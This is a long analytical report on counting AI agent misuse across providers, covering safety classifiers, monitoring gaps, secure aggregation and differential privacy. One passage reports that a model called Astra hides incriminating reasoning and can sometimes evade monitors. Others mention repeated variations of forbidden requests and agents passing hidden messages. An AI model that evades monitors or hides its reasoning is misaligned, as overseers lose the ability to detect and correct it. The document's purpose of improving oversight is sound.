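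Tamkin and colleagues had a language model score a random sample of real conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. They then grouped the conversations by subject and compared each group's average score with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounts for about half of the variance in the other. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group of requests for uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they wrongly flagged résumé advice, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

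The classifiers date from 2024, the material they missed was mostly sexual, and the comparison treated the model's scores as correct, though they were also a machine's judgement. Still, the comparison shows a weakness of counts in general. A classifier that always catches 60% of some activity can track the trend, because the count doubles when the activity doubles. But if people move from a kind of activity it catches 60% of the time to one it catches 31% of the time, the count falls by almost half while the total activity stays the same.

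A change of model could have the same effect. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the model before it. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better behaviour, which its other alignment tests also support. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which is part of what the monitor examines, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers ask it to. Some of the drop could therefore come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour. Anyone who published weekly counts would have the same doubt about each new model.

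### Sessions outside the count

Some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider keeps nothing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company doesn't store prompts or answers once it has processed a request, and its staff can't review them, though programs still examine them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes zero data retention as the provider analysing content and then discarding it. A provider could therefore count each request as it passes through and keep only the total.

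It can't connect requests with each other. OpenAI's existing checks for these customers judge each interaction alone. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' storage when such customers use its most capable models, and it gives this problem as the reason. Its examples include an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work, and state-sponsored espionage, which shows up only across many requests. The split project from the five cases exploits the same weakness.

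Other gaps come from the way customers connect to the model. OpenAI doesn't monitor Astra for misalignment in one developer interface, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. In another, it monitors every request but can't join requests into one session if they carry no lasting identifier. Tamkin and colleagues left all business customers out of their published results, including those who connect their own software to the model. A count with the same exclusion would miss many companies' agents.

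Changing gaps are worse than constant ones. Suppose a fifth of the customers in the ordinary week move to accounts whose sessions the provider can't count. The number of probing sessions falls from 1,800 to 1,440 although nothing has become safer. If probing among the remaining customers then rises by a quarter, the count returns to 1,800 and the week looks normal. To prevent this misreading, the provider would need to publish the number of sessions it examined next to the number it flagged.

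Both companies are building systems that should narrow the gap without showing content to their staff. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with the customer's keys. When it finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, which is nearly all that a tally requires. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design, except that the alerts go to the customer. If somebody used a bank's account to develop a cyberweapon, the bank would be alerted, but the session would not be included in any total unless the bank reported it or Anthropic kept a tally.

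### Inspection compared with an identity tag

Someone who opposes identity codes on civil-liberties grounds has good reason to oppose inspecting agents' activity as well. An identity tag shows a website whose agent has arrived, while inspection examines everyone's requests, including questions about an illness or a lawyer. If a harmless request is wrongly flagged as dangerous, a stranger can end up reading the conversation. People who hesitate to use an agent that carries their name may hesitate just as much if they know that a program inspects every request.

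The simplest answer is that providers already inspect content and would continue to do so if every agent had an identity code, so counting existing labels intrudes very little further. This is convincing for large commercial providers as they operate today, but not for a provider that wants to offer a service without inspecting content. A legal duty to count would forbid such a service, whereas an identity scheme would not.

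A more ambitious approach is to label transcripts inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes a Google system that does this. A user's device encrypts a transcript and uploads it. Inside the sealed area, a language model assigns it a topic, handling one upload at a time and clearing its state in between. Only totals with random noise added leave the sealed area. Google has used the system to learn what people record with its Recorder app. Outsiders can check which software has access to the uploads, because Google publishes the code and enters each version in a public log.

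Sealed labelling has drawbacks. The people who run the machines may still learn something from the length of the encrypted data or the time a task takes, and Cheu and colleagues say their system doesn't yet prevent this. They also used a small model, with four billion parameters, on ordinary processors. A small model will probably make more mistakes, and the billion-session example leaves almost no room for them. Worse, sealing prevents people from reading flagged sessions and correcting the labels, so a provider could test its classifier on artificial sessions but not on the ones it was counting. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on such systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

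### Counting without the content

A provider could also count session metadata without reading the content, such as which tools the agent used, how often it sent requests and how many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) it consumed. This needs no classifier and would also work for zero-retention customers. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for records of agents' activity, which would include the model, the tools it called and the data it accessed. With a common format, different providers' counts could be added together, though a record of which data an agent accessed is already close to content.

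Metadata shows sudden changes in volume well. Two million sessions a week is about 200 a minute, so one operator who starts 1,000 agents in one minute raises the number of launches that minute sixfold. The Tor botnet appeared in data of this kind, and the agents' messages before the Hugging Face break-in could have appeared in a count of files written to the package store. But a company that starts 1,000 agents to check its invoices produces the same spike, and metadata may not be enough to tell the two apart.

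The surge across many operators is harder to see in metadata. Suppose that 100,000 sessions run commands against outside servers in an ordinary week, most for ordinary reasons. The surge adds 1,800 sessions, or 1.8%. That is enough to trigger an alarm if sessions are independent, but if they come in batches of 50, it takes about 6,700 extra sessions. Counting only sessions labeled as probing would have reduced the 100,000 to a few thousand and made the surge obvious. Metadata will also miss a single grave act or a project split into parts, and an attacker who knows which quantities the provider counts can work more slowly.

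### Who decides what is dangerous

At present the companies decide what to look for. OpenAI has its list of threats, and Anthropic trains classifiers from its written rules. Anthropic's new system for businesses looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen passwords and access keys, which customers want to know about. Governments already define a few categories. The law requires OpenAI to report apparent images of child sexual abuse, and OpenAI keeps images flagged as such for human review, even under contracts that otherwise promise to keep nothing.

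A provider can add categories quickly, because it only has to change the instructions to the language model or train a new classifier. Tamkin and colleagues describe how Anthropic used the same system to look for unforeseen dangers after giving its model control of a computer, to find people reselling access to the model, and to examine conversations about US politics before the 2024 election. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which is ordinary political work but against its terms. Anthropic was enforcing its own rules, and customers could go elsewhere. But a government that could add categories to a compulsory count could ask how many people were using agents to organise protests.

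The answer would name nobody but could still do harm. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that totals can reveal sensitive things about a community without revealing anything about any one person. Their system limits this risk by not supporting analysis by place. Trusted hardware would not prevent this harm. In Google's design, outsiders can check the policy that specifies the privacy guarantee, but that policy doesn't include the exact instructions to the language model. They can therefore confirm that only noisy totals come out, but not that the model is counting what the operator claims. Google could presumably close this gap by adding the instructions to the public log.

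Widening a category also makes it harder to detect a rise in the behaviour it originally covered. If officials add 50,000 sessions a week of some minor offence to the 1,800 probing sessions, the smallest rise in probing that sets off an alarm goes from 7% to 38%, even if all sessions are independent. But a fixed list can't include techniques that nobody has thought of yet, such as agents passing messages in folder names. One compromise is to allow changes but publish the old and new counts side by side for some weeks, with the wording of both definitions, so that nobody mistakes a new definition for a new danger. Providers may resist publishing the wording because it also helps attackers avoid being counted. OpenAI already withholds parts of its safeguards report for that reason.

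## Adding up reports without seeing them

Once each provider has labelled its own sessions, someone has to add up the counts from different companies. A provider may not want a regulator, let alone a competitor, to know how many of its customers' agents probed other people's systems last week. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let a collector learn the total without learning each provider's count. Its several methods differ mainly in whom the participants have to trust.

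### Splitting each count into shares

The three providers in the earlier example counted 412, 95 and 1,310 probing sessions in a week. They agree on three servers, run by organisations that are unlikely to conspire with each other, such as a regulator, a university and a civil-liberties group. Each provider splits its count into three random-looking numbers, called shares, and sends one to each server. Everyone keeps only the last four digits of any sum, so 10,412 becomes 412. Provider A picks 7,205 and 1,648 at random, then sets the third share to 1,559 so that the three add up to 10,412.

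| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum (last four digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 7,205 | 1,648 | 1,559 | 412 |
| Provider B | 3,990 | 8,317 | 7,788 | 95 |
| Provider C | 6,054 | 2,471 | 2,785 | 1,310 |
| Total published by the server | 7,249 | 2,436 | 2,132 | 1,817 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes the result. Anyone can then add the three published numbers and get 1,817.

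If servers 1 and 2 pool what provider A sent them, they have 7,205 and 1,648. The missing share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9,999, and each possibility gives a different count for provider A, so the two servers have learned nothing about that count. A faster computer wouldn't help them. Only all three servers together could work it out. Because the arithmetic wraps around at 10,000, a true total of 11,817 would also come out as 1,817, so real systems use a much larger limit.

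*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017), which describes a system built on such shares, suggests several ways to choose who runs the servers. A company could hire an outside auditor or a non-profit to run one of them. A multinational could put its servers in different countries, so that police who seized the server in one country could not identify anyone.

### Masks that cancel out

Providers can also use a single collector. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that lets phones help train a model, such as one that predicts the next word in a text message, without revealing any one phone's contribution. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its contribution and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out in the total.

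Suppose A and B agree on 6,120, A and C on 2,845, and B and C on 9,307. Again keeping four digits:

- A sends 412 + 6,120 + 2,845 = 9,377.
- B sends 95 − 6,120 + 9,307 = 3,282.
- C sends 1,310 − 2,845 − 9,307 = −10,842, which becomes 9,158 after adding 20,000.

The collector adds the three messages, gets 21,817 and keeps 1,817.

If C drops out before reporting, the collector's sum is 12,659, which still includes the masks that C's report would have cancelled. To allow for this, each participant gives the others shares of the secret key that generates its masks before reporting. A and B can then reconstruct C's masks and remove them, which leaves 507, their combined total.

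This repair is unsafe if C was only slow, because the collector can subtract the masks it has learned from C's late message and read 1,310. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each participant add another mask of its own and split that among the others too. For each participant, the others reveal either the key to the shared masks (if it dropped out) or its private mask (if it didn't), and never both.

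According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), which proposes a lower-overhead method, the scheme with three providers can tolerate one dropout and keep reports private from one curious participant if the collector follows the rules. A cheating collector could tell different providers different things about who had dropped out. Under the conditions that Bonawitz and colleagues prove, three providers can't tolerate any dropouts if they want protection from a cheating collector helped by one of them.

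The participants don't need independent servers, but they do need to know that the other participants are real. Otherwise the collector could pose as all the others, receive all the shares of one provider's key and read that provider's count. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues have participants register their keys on a public list. This is easy for a few well-known AI companies. If millions of operators reported directly instead, they would have to register too. The list would hold keys, not records of what each operator's agents did, but a register of operators is part of what aggregate telemetry is meant to avoid.

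### Proofs that a report is well formed

In the basic share scheme, any participant can ruin the total. If provider B splits 9,000 instead of 95, the servers will publish 722, and nobody can tell that anything is wrong, because shares of 9,000 look just as random as shares of 95.

Prio solves this by having each provider attach a proof to its report. The servers agree on a rule for valid reports, for example that a count must lie between 0 and 4,095. The provider writes its count as 12 binary digits and proves that each digit b is 0 or 1, which is true exactly when b × (b − 1) = 0. This takes 12 multiplications. The servers can add their shares without talking to each other, but they can't multiply that way, so the provider does the multiplications and sends shares of the intermediate results.

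The provider constructs two polynomials, f and g, whose values at the points 1 to 12 are the two numbers multiplied in each step. A third polynomial, h, is the product of f and g, so its values at those points are the results. The servers check whether f × g equals h at a random point. If the provider has cheated on the multiplications, f × g and h are different polynomials of degree at most 24, so they agree at no more than 24 points. Most of Prio's tests used arithmetic with about 10²⁶ possible numbers, so a cheating provider has almost no chance of passing. The servers learn only that the report is valid.

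Prio keeps reports secret if at least one server is honest, meaning that it follows the rules and doesn't share what it receives. But the total is right only if all the servers are honest, since a server that adds 500 to its subtotal raises the published total by 500. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh accepted this weakness because fixing it would reduce privacy. A three-server system that could produce the right total despite one dishonest server could keep reports secret from any single server, but not from two working together.

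Prio is fast enough to be practical. On five servers in different parts of the world, it was 5.7 times slower than collecting the same data without privacy protection, while a system using older proofs was 267 times slower.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has been working on a standard that can use Prio. In the draft, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), many clients send shares of their measurements to two servers, at least one of which has to be honest. Version 20 came out on 21 October 2026. The working group has reached consensus on the draft, but it still needs a write-up, another revision and expert review, and it is waiting for a document that it refers to. The group had planned to submit it in December 2023.

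The companion draft *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies the cryptography for Prio3, a faster version of Prio, and Poplar1, which finds every text held by a minimum number of participants. In Poplar1, the servers count how many texts begin with each letter, drop the beginnings that are too rare, extend the others by another letter and count again.

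If the texts were the addresses of outside servers that agents contact, Poplar1 could find an address that agents from hundreds of accounts had begun to visit, even if nobody had thought to look for it.

### PrivCount on the Tor network

Researchers have already used secret shares to measure Tor, a live network whose operators want to limit what they learn. Each relay sees a small part of the traffic, much as each AI provider sees part of agent activity. In 2016, Rob Jansen and Aaron Johnson of the US Naval Research Laboratory presented PrivCount, which adds up counts from several relays without revealing any one relay's count.

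In PrivCount, each relay starts a measurement by drawing random numbers, which it sends to several servers called share keepers. It adds the numbers to its counters and deletes its own copies. The counters then look random, so someone who seizes the relay halfway through learns nothing from them about the traffic so far. At the end, the relays send their counters to a tally server, and each share keeper sends the sum of the random numbers it received. The tally server subtracts these sums to get the total. One honest share keeper is enough to protect the individual counts. PrivCount also adds noise, so the published totals aren't exact.

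In 2018, a team including Jansen and Johnson used PrivCount and a related tool for counting distinct items to study how people use Tor. They estimated that Tor had about eight million daily users, roughly four times as many as previously believed. They also found that more than 90% of attempted connections to sites hosted inside the network failed, a pattern that automated software with outdated addresses would produce. They measured only traffic at their own relays, a small share of the total, and scaled up the results.

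PrivCount shows that independent parties can run such a system on sensitive traffic and learn something new from it. But its protection against seizure would matter less for an AI provider that keeps sessions for 30 days, because anyone who seized those sessions could redo the count.

### Google's sealed servers

Shares and masks can only add up numbers that the participants have already worked out. The Google system that labels transcripts inside trusted execution environments, which Cheu and colleagues described in October 2025, does the labelling as well as the adding. It is also an alternative to finding several independent organisations to run servers, because it relies on the sealed hardware instead. A report passes through it in six steps:

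1. The user's device obtains an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in sealed hardware. The device checks that the key service's software appears in a public log.
2. The device encrypts its data and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data, the strength of the privacy guarantee and the number of times the data may be used. The policy must be in the public log too.
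3. Google's ordinary servers store the encrypted upload and pass it on. They can't read it, because the key service gives the decryption key only to sealed programs that the policy lists.
4. A language model inside the sealed hardware labels the upload.
5. Other sealed programs limit how much each upload can add to the statistics, add up the labels and add noise.
6. The key service releases the key to the result only after it has recorded that these uploads have been used.

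The record in the last step prevents Google from repeating the calculation to average away the noise. An operator could erase the record by restarting the key service, but that would also erase the decryption keys, because the service keeps both in memory.

Expiry dates work in a similar way. The key service erases old keys, so nobody can decrypt the uploads afterward. The service relies on a clock that Google controls, but Google would gain little by changing it. If the clock ran far behind, new keys would already have expired when devices received them, and the devices would upload nothing. If it ran far ahead, new keys would not be valid yet, and the service would also erase the keys to earlier uploads. Still, outsiders can't verify that the system deletes data on time.

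This design requires users to trust the sealed hardware and its manufacturer, but not Google's staff. Cheu and colleagues assume that the manufacturer (AMD, in the systems Google was running) is independent of Google and doesn't collude with it. They leave some side channels (indirect leaks) open, including data length, timing and the pattern in which a program reads and writes memory.

Another gap is that the system protects each upload separately. If one person's phone uploads 20 recordings, the noise hides any one of them but may not hide that the same person made 20 recordings about an illness. For now, Google addresses this by having devices upload on a schedule, such as once a week. Cheu and colleagues plan to put an identifier inside the encrypted part of each upload, so that sealed programs can group a person's uploads and limit their combined contribution. In a count of AI agents,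 the current design would treat an operator with 1,000 agents as 1,000 separate units, making the operator easier to detect and less private.

Google's design protects data from the company that collects it, but an AI provider that runs an ordinary service has already processed the transcripts on its own machines. Sealed labelling would help such a provider's customers only if the agent's model also ran in sealed hardware or on the customer's computer. Sealed labelling could help more when several providers want a common count. If three companies' classifiers define "probing" differently, cryptography can't make their counts comparable. The companies could instead send encrypted sessions to one sealed classifier and get a single total without reading each other's sessions. But their customers might well object to transcripts leaving the provider, even encrypted.

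### What an exact total reveals

Secure aggregation hides the individual numbers, but the total can still reveal them. Barnes and colleagues give the simplest example, a total of one report, which is the report itself. At the request of the person overseeing the draft's progress, they revised the introduction in their August 2026 version so that it no longer presents these protocols as an alternative to differential privacy.

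Two totals that differ by one participant are nearly as revealing. Suppose the collector publishes a total of 1,817 probing sessions for all three providers. An official then asks for the same week's total for only the providers with an office in the capital, which excludes provider B, and the collector publishes 1,722. Anyone can subtract the second total from the first and learn that B had 95 probing sessions, even though the servers followed every rule and no share leaked.

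Provider B could also miss a week because of a technical fault. If A and C then count 405 and 1,290, the total falls from 1,817 to 1,695, and a competitor might infer that B had about 122 sessions the week before. That estimate is 27 too high, because A's and C's counts also changed, but it is close enough to show that B is small. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh warn that an attacker could cause such an absence by forcing one participant offline. The draft standard blocks the exact version of this trick within one measurement task, because each report can count towards only one batch and the collector can collect each batch only once. The standard can't stop people from comparing successive weeks.

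In a small group, providers can work out each other's counts even when every provider reports. If A and B share their counts, they can subtract both from the total of 1,817 and get C's 1,310. If there were only two providers, each could calculate the other's count from every release. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because the calculation uses only the released total and the providers' own counts.

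The leak in these cases exposes a company's business secret rather than a customer's private life, since each provider's count already combines many customers. If operators reported their own counts, the same subtraction would reveal what one operator's agents did. The usual defence is to add noise to the total, but this makes it less accurate.

### False reports and fake participants

Range proofs can reject absurd values but not plausible false ones. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of a car that can't report a speed of 100,000 km/h but can report a wrong speed within the allowed range. Provider C can likewise report 310 probing sessions instead of 1,310, and its proof will be valid. The total will fall to 817, and the public will think the danger has more than halved.

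Secrecy makes this lie harder to catch. A regulator who saw C's weekly figures would question a sudden fall of 1,000, but one who sees only the total doesn't know which provider to ask. The regulator could require each provider to keep a signed copy of its report, and an inspector could later compare some of these copies with the provider's logs. This check would have to happen outside the cryptography.

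Providers can also exaggerate their reports. The limit on a report has to be high enough for the largest provider, so it is loose for the small ones. Under the limit of 4,095, provider B can report 4,095 instead of 95, which more than triples the total to 5,817. Counting each session as its own report of 0 or 1 would limit every false report to a change of one, but a dishonest provider could still invent sessions.

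Fake participants are a bigger problem when the participants are operators or devices. A common safeguard is a minimum group size, where the collector publishes a count only if, say, at least 50 operators contributed to it. An attacker who wants to know what one hospital's agents are doing can register 49 fake operators that all report zero. The group then meets the minimum, and the published total is the hospital's own number. Cheu and colleagues want to add a minimum group size to Google's system, but only where users are willing to trust the system's operator not to invent uploads.

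They also explain how an attacker could use fake uploads to learn a secret from a calculation that looks harmless. Before adding up the labels, Google's system estimates the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per upload, so that it can limit each upload's influence. Suppose Alice's upload belongs either to the category "normal" alone or to both "normal" and "embarrassing", and an attacker mixes it with 82 fake uploads in one category and 17 in both. If Alice's upload is in one category, 83 of the 100 uploads are, and the 83rd percentile is 1. If hers is in both, the percentile is 2. An exact percentile would therefore reveal Alice's secret, so Google's system adds noise to this step as well.

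Sealed hardware doesn't prevent false reports either. It can guarantee that the approved program processed the uploads, but not that a provider uploaded all its sessions or that the sessions were real. Registration with verified keys makes fake participants harder to create, as it does for pairwise masking. This solves most of that problem among known providers, but anonymous operators would each have to prove to someone that they exist.

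### Where exact totals help

Providers can use exact totals to find dangers spread too thinly for any of them to notice alone. Suppose probing rises by 8% at every provider, and each one uses the three-standard-deviation rule, treating sessions as independent.

| | Normal week | Rise of 8% | Rise needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 412 | 33 | 61 |
| Provider B | 95 | 8 | 29 |
| Provider C | 1,310 | 105 | 109 |
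| All three | 1,817 | 146 | 128 |

The combined alarm goes off even though no single provider's does. The providers can compute the total without revealing their own counts or adding noise. If sessions come in batches of 50, all the thresholds are about seven times higher, so the rise would also have to be about seven times larger to give the same pattern. In the surge across many operators, probing sessions double, so a large provider would probably notice it alone, and the combined total mainly shows that the surge isn't limited to one company.

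The gain could be greater for a project split over 40 accounts with three providers. If the accounts' software has the same technical fingerprint, each provider might see it on only 13 or 14 accounts and notice nothing unusual. A protocol like Poplar1, set to reveal fingerprints shared by at least 30 accounts, would find it by counting across all three providers. This works only if the operator carelessly leaves the same fingerprint everywhere.

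Exact totals also preserve small numbers, so a single reported break-in at a power company would alert the other providers and the government at once. But a total of one can be as revealing as a name if people know which power company just had an outage.

Competitors could also combine figures that help explain a fall in flagged sessions, such as the number of sessions they examined, even if each company considers its own figure commercially sensitive.

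A regulator could get the same information more simply by asking each provider for its count and promising to keep it confidential. It could then also spot a provider whose numbers looked wrong, which it can't do under secure aggregation. The case for cryptography is strongest when the providers don't all trust any one regulator, for instance because they are based in rival countries. Each side could run one of the servers, so neither would have to rely on the other's promise of secrecy, though they would still have to rely on each other for an honest total.

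## Differential privacy and rare events

Random noise can stop people from working out one participant's number by subtraction, as they could with provider B's 95 probing sessions. But early warning also depends on noticing differences between totals, so noise that hides a participant may hide an attack too. Differential privacy is a rule for deciding how much noise to add. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau used a version of it for the 2020 census.

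### The definition

Imagine two versions of a week's data that are identical except for one protected unit, such as one agent session. Such data sets are neighbours. A program that publishes noisy statistics is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

P(result from D lies in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ lies in S).

The probabilities come only from the noise, and the rule holds in both directions because D and D′ are interchangeable. One unit can make a result at most 10.5% more likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and 148 times as likely at ε = 5.

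*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper about the census, explains that under differential privacy, one person's participation changes the odds of correctly guessing a secret by a factor of at most e^ε, even if the guesser knows everything about everybody else. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain operator's agent probed a bank last week. A release at ε = 1 can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%. No later analysis of the release can weaken this guarantee, and it holds even if the official knows the code that produced the release and the scale of the noise.

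Nobody can calculate the right ε, and *Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* (2019) calls the choice a question of policy. The paper describes 0.01 as extremely conservative and 1 as still giving very meaningful protection. It also notes that the amount of data needed to detect an effect often grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

### The Laplace mechanism on a small count

Suppose a provider publishes the weekly number of agent break-ins at power companies, which is normally zero. One session can change this count by at most 1, a maximum called the count's sensitivity. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number x drawn with probability density 1/(2b) × e^(−|x|/b), where the scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε. At ε = 1, the scale is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of √2 × b, or about 1.4. The noise lies between −1 and 1 about 63% of the time and is more than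 3 away from zero about 5% of the time.

If the published number is 2.4, the true count could easily be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The density at 2.4 is proportional to e^(−2.4) if the true count is 0 and to e^(−1.4) if it is 1, so the result is about 2.7 times as likely with one break-in as with none. This is the largest ratio any published number can give, and it is the limit that differential privacy sets at ε = 1.

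If an analyst wants an alarm that goes off in only 1% of quiet weeks, the threshold for the noisy count has to be about 3.9, because the noise exceeds that level 1% of the time. In a week with one real break-in, the noise has to exceed 2.9 to trigger the alarm, which happens 2.7% of the time. The analyst will therefore miss the break-in about 36 times out of 37.

### A limit on every detector

A cleverer alarm can't do better. Let A be the set of all published results that make the analyst raise an alarm, whatever method the analyst uses. Let the false-alarm rate be α, the probability that the result falls in A in a quiet week. Adding one unit to the data multiplies this probability by at most e^ε. Adding another unit multiplies it by at most e^ε again, so after k units

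detection rate ≤ e^(kε) × α.

The same argument limits how fast missed alarms can become rarer, since each added unit can cut the probability of a miss by at most a factor of e^ε. With many units, this is the tighter limit. Together they give the highest possible detection rates for an alarm with 1% false alarms:

| Protected units involved | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 20% |
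| 2 | 1.2% | 7.4% | 96% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 20% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The simple alarm on the power-company count comes within half a percentage point of every figure in the ε = 1 column, so a better method would gain almost nothing.

*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) presents this kind of limit as equivalent to differential privacy, because any test for one record must have either many false positives or many misses. *Distribution-Invariant Differential Privacy* (2021) uses the same algebra for repeated releases about the same person. The factor is e^(Mε) for M releases, so more releases make detection easier and privacy weaker. *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2026) proves a minimum for the average amount of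 data that a common kind of private test must collect before it can raise an alarm.

Differential privacy hides a single act by a single unit by design. The same guarantee covers an attacker and someone who once asked an agent about a rare illness, so a release that reliably showed the attack would reliably show the illness too. Better engineering can't fix this while ε stays at 1 and every unit is protected equally.

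But if five unrelated operators each break into a power company in the same week, the alarm goes off 83% of the time, even though the provider protects every operator at ε = 1. With ten operators it goes off 99.9% of the time. Private statistics therefore hide what one unit does, but not every rare event. At ε = 1, an event in a normally empty category becomes detectable once about five units take part. This assumes that the labels are right, since false flags would make the category's count vary even in quiet weeks.

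### Large counts hardly suffer

In the ordinary week, the count of 1,800 probing sessions has a standard deviation of about 42 if the sessions are independent. If the provider protects single sessions at ε = 1, it adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. Because independent variances add, the total standard deviation rises from 42.43 to 42.45, and the alarm threshold of 127 extra sessions barely changes.

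The noise has a variance of 2/ε², while a count of independent sessions has a variance equal to its average. At ε = 1, the noise therefore exceeds ordinary fluctuation only in categories that average fewer than two sessions a week. That threshold rises to 200 sessions a week at ε = 0.1 and 20,000 at ε = 0.01.

General methods of making statistical tests private seem to need much more data. *The Test of Tests* (2023) describes one that works with any test by running it on several subsamples of the data. At ε = 1, it needs at most five times as much data to match a non-private test that detects an effect 80% of the time with 5% false alarms. A simple count of a common activity loses far less accuracy, because one session is such a small part of the total.

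Accuracy also depends on who adds the noise. If a million operators each added noise of scale 1 before reporting, the total would have a standard deviation of about 1,400, enough to obscure the 1,800 probing sessions. Cheu and colleagues explain that systems in which each participant protects its own report this way give less useful results than systems that add noise once, after summing the reports. Secure aggregation allows a compromise in which each participant adds too little noise to protect its report alone, but the sum contains about as much noise as if it had been added once, centrally.

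The noise itself does little harm to national counts. The decisions to protect whole operators, discover categories from the data, and split the total into many cells do much more harm.

### Protecting whole operators

Without a limit on how many probing sessions one operator can add to the count, no finite amount of noise could hide every operator's contribution. The provider therefore has to set a contribution cap, the most sessions it will count from any one operator. If the cap is 50 and an operator runs 1,000 probing sessions, the provider counts 50. The sensitivity is then 50, so the noise needs a scale of 50/ε.

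If each operator's contribution is capped at c, the noise has scale c/ε, so one operator can add at most ε times the noise scale, whatever the cap. Raising the cap lets more of the thousand agents into the count but increases the noise in the same proportion. At ε = 1, the operator adds at most one noise scale, or 0.7 standard deviations of the noise.

The table shows how the cap affects the ordinary week, assuming that ε = 1 and that the 1,800 probing sessions come from 36 operators running 50 each.

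| Cap per operator | Ordinary count | Standard deviation without noise | Standard deviation of the noise | Rise needed for an alarm | Added by 600 operators with 3 sessions each | Added by one operator with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 6 | 1.4 | 18 | 600 | 1 |
| 3 | 108 | 18 | 4.2 | 55 | 1,800 | 3 |
| 50 | 1,800 | 300 | 71 | 925 | 1,800 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,800 | 300 | 1,414 | 4,337 | 1,800 | 1,000 |

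The operator with a thousand agents never comes close to triggering the alarm. The broad surge triggers it easily under a low cap, because the cap also reduces ordinary fluctuation, but a cap of 1,000 hides the surge.

A low cap can make a surge easier to detect than it would be in exact, uncapped totals. Without a cap, detecting a surge takes 300 new operators with three sessions each, enough to reach the threshold of 900. With a cap of 3, it takes only 19, because the cap stops a few heavy users from dominating the count.

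When no cap is specified, Google's system sets one at the 83rd percentile of what units contribute, which it estimates from a random part of the data. Cheu and colleagues designed it so that the estimate falls between the 73rd and 93rd percentiles in 90% of cases. They warn that a cap that is too low biases the results downwards and one that is too high makes them too noisy, so a value near what most units contribute is a sensible compromise for product statistics. For early warning, however, such a cap limits how much is counted from unusually active operators, who may be the ones the provider should be looking for.

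The Tor botnet shows how much the choice of unit affects an estimate. If Tor had been able to group its clients by operator and cap each group's contribution, the botnet would have counted as one or a few users, and the estimate would hardly have changed.

Protecting operators also requires the provider to know which sessions belong to the same operator. Opponents of agent identity may dislike that, although the provider could keep the link to itself. Most providers would probably protect accounts instead, so an operator with accounts at three companies would count as three units. If each company protects its own account at ε = 1, the operator's combined protection is only ε = 3. But an operator who spreads 1,000 probing agents over 40 accounts to look smaller still adds 120 sessions under a cap of 3 per account, more than twice the 55 needed for an alarm.

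Protecting a whole provider's number is harder still. To hide whether provider B had 95 probing sessions or none, the collector would have to cap every provider's count at the same level and add noise in proportion to the cap. With a cap of 1,500, high enough for provider C's 1,310, the noise at ε = 1 would have a scale of 1,500, nearly as large as the total of 1,817. With only three providers, differential privacy can protect their customers' information, but it can't hide each provider's number without making the total too noisy to use.

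### Categories nobody listed

If a provider publishes a fixed list of categories, it can add noise to each count, including the zeros. It must report every category, even those with no activity, and drop activity that fits none of them. *Differentially private partition selection* (Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues, 2022) covers the case where the provider finds the categories in the data. Suppose it publishes a count for every outside server that agents contacted. If only one operator's agents contacted a certain server, the server's appearance in the list reveals that operator's activity, however noisy the count is.

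No program can publish such a list under the definition given above, because the server would have some chance of appearing if the operator took part and no chance if it didn't. Providers therefore use a weaker version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality:

P(result from D lies in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ lies in S) + δ.

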